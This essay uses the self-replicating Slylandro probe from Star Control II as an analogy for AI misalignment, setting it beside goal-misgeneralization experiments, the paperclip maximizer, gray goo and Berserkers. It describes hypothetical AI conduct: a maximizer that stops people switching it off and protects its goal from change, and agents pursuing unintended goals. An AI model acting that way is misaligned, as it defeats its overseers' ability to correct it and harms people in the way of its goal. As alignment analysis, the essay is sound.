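| 10 | 10 | 10,240 |
| 18 | 2 | 524,288 |
| 19 | 1 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The best plans spend 18 or 19 of the 20 cycles copying, so the Slylandro were right to want a lot of copying early on. But a probe that always acts on its highest priority never stops copying, so it holds no conversations. The Slylandro needed a rule for when to switch from copying to talking, which a fixed ranking can't include.

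The calculation leaves out the worse problem that the probes take material from the people they are supposed to meet. Making contact requires probes, building probes requires material, and ships contain material. Each step is reasonable in isolation, but the probe has no way to check it against the steps before it.

### Trained systems that confuse means and ends

A trained AI system can also come to treat a means as an end, even if no one enters a wrong number. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a simple grid world while monsters chased it. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but each destroyed the next monster that ran into the agent.

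The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which there were almost always monsters around, and then tested it for 200 steps. After the first 25 steps the monsters were often all gone, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though shields were useful only as protection from monsters. A second agent, trained in episodes of 100 steps, had experienced a world without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

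The same researchers gave a large language model ten examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that the model was to ask the user for before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it still asked, "What's 6?"

These are cases of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations although its training feedback was correct. One way to distinguish this from misspecification is to apply the makers' own scoring to the bad behavior. In the grid world, an unnecessary shield earns zero, so the scoring was right and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. The probe's table gives taking a ship apart a priority of 999, so the fault is in the table. The probe also never learned anything, so it could not have misgeneralized from training.

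The remedies differ too. The Slylandro have to correct their probe's settings. The agent Shah and colleagues studied needed more varied training, because its scoring contained no error.

### Paperclips, gray goo and Berserkers

The probe resembles the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, but people disagree about the thought experiment's lesson. According to Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers assume that the AI's makers told it to manufacture paperclips, and that the fault was a badly stated goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-safety writer who came up with the story, has since said he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that seems arbitrary to humans. Researchers call a badly stated goal an outer alignment failure, and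 a failure to instill the stated goal an inner alignment failure.

The probe matches the popular version of the story. It would match Yudkowsky's version only if the Slylandro had entered good priorities and the probe had dismantled ships anyway.

In both versions, the paperclip maximizer is far more capable than the probe. It makes itself more intelligent, stops people from switching it off and protects its goal from change, because doing so leads to more paperclips. It also works out for itself that it needs all the matter within reach, while the probe seeks materials only because that behavior is in its table. Alignment Forum allows for a less intelligent maximizer that takes over by some narrow trick. Self-replication would be a good way to do this, but the probe makes no attempt to keep control.

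The probe is a poor example of a machine scheming against its makers. It doesn't resist shutdown, since it obeys the self-destruct code and flies home to owners who can change its settings. It doesn't deceive anyone either, since it announces that it is about to break up its victim's ship.

Gray goo, a term the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler coined in 1986, is a scenario in which tiny self-replicating machines consume all life on Earth. The danger comes from the copying itself, whatever the makers intended, because the machines can feed on living things and multiply faster than anyone can stop them. Sagan and Newman had a similar worry about self-replicating probes, which they considered too much like viruses for anyone to build, according to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*. The Slylandro's probes multiply in the same way, but copying alone wouldn't have made them attack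 ships while there were plenty of asteroids. Drexler later argued that nobody needs to build runaway replicators because machines in fixed locations can do the manufacturing, but the Slylandro had nowhere to put a factory.

To a crew under attack, the probes would look most like the Berserkers in Fred Saberhagen's stories, which began in 1963. The Berserkers are self-replicating war machines that a species called the Builders made to exterminate its enemies. They did so, then exterminated the Builders too. Unlike the Berserkers, the probe has no behavior for attacking anyone. But in both cases a rule was missing. The Builders either forgot to exempt themselves or lost the exemption through a malfunction, and the probe had no rule to spare ships.

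One fan theory on TV Tropes is that the probes were also weapons, and that the Melnorme, who couldn't fight the Ur-Quan directly, let the probes spread until there were enough to overwhelm the Ur-Quan fleets. Other contributors have good objections. The Melnorme couldn't have known that their customers would enter 999, and they would have made a weapon fire its missiles. If they wanted the probes to spread, it also made little sense to wait for somebody to buy the first one.

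The theory is probably wrong, but it is useful because it shows that whether a setting is misspecified depends on whose wishes we compare it with. If the theory were true, the 999 setting would be a terrible mistake by the Slylandro but exactly what the Melnorme wanted.

### Priorities that nobody can look up

The probe is an imperfect analogy for present AI, mainly because we can read the probe's priorities. The 999 looks suspicious at a glance, and the Slylandro can correct it by changing one entry. Training shapes a modern AI model's behavior by adjusting a vast number of internal values, none of which has a label such as "communicate" or "seek materials". Its developers have to infer its aims from what it does or from its internal activity.

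Behavior can be misleading because different aims can produce the same behavior. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned points for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training, it could do well by following a bot that knew the order, so an observer might have concluded that it aimed to visit the spheres correctly. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, losing more and more points. They could tell the two aims apart only by making them conflict. A similar test for a language model would teach it that its users want one thing and the grader that scores its training rewards another, then check which one it does.

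Researchers can interpret some of a model's internal activity, but nobody yet has a complete account of how a large model works.

The Slylandro could read the probe's priorities and had entered the 999 themselves, but they still didn't foresee what it would do. The table of priorities helped only afterwards, when a visitor had told them about the attacks and they needed to find the cause.

The probe's table may be a better model of the instructions people give an AI system than of the system itself. Someone who tells an AI agent to finish a job whatever it takes has done something like entering a 999 in that table. They can reread and change the instruction, but they can't look up how much weight the agent gives it.

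### Who cites the probe

Nearly everyone who has written about the probe was writing about the game. Ultronomicon has the fullest account, which covers the program and how to fly the ship. TV Tropes has the theories about the Melnorme's motives.

Game critics mention the probe briefly. CRPG Addict at first thought the probes were the main quest, then found they were a side quest. Hardcore Gaming 101 attributes their aggression to "a simple programming mistake" but says more about how aggravating they are early in the game, when they can catch the player anywhere in HyperSpace and easily destroy most ships. Both critics blame the programming, but neither uses it to make a point about machines in general.

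Jimmy Maher's essay *Star Control II* (2018) covers the game's design and history at length without mentioning the probe. One of Maher's readers recommends in a comment not solving the probe problem "for a long while", because destroyed probes provide so many resources. Hardcore Gaming 101's *Now and Forever* traces the game's influence on later ones, including *Mass Effect* and *Stellaris*. It suggests that the Slylandro were the model for a *Stellaris* species that also lives in a gas giant, but it doesn't mention their probe. Pistol Shrimp, the original designers' current studio, mentioned the probe in its review of 2022 only to joke that players had broken it.

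Web searches for the probe by name, together with "AI alignment", "LessWrong" (a forum where many AI-safety researchers post) or "Hacker News" (a technology forum), turn up no AI-safety text that discusses it. Such searches could easily miss a remark in an academic paper or a Reddit thread, so a few may exist. One possible reason the probe is so rarely discussed is that it takes longer to explain than the paperclip maximizer, which needs only a sentence. Explaining the probe requires saying who bought it, who sold it and what they changed.
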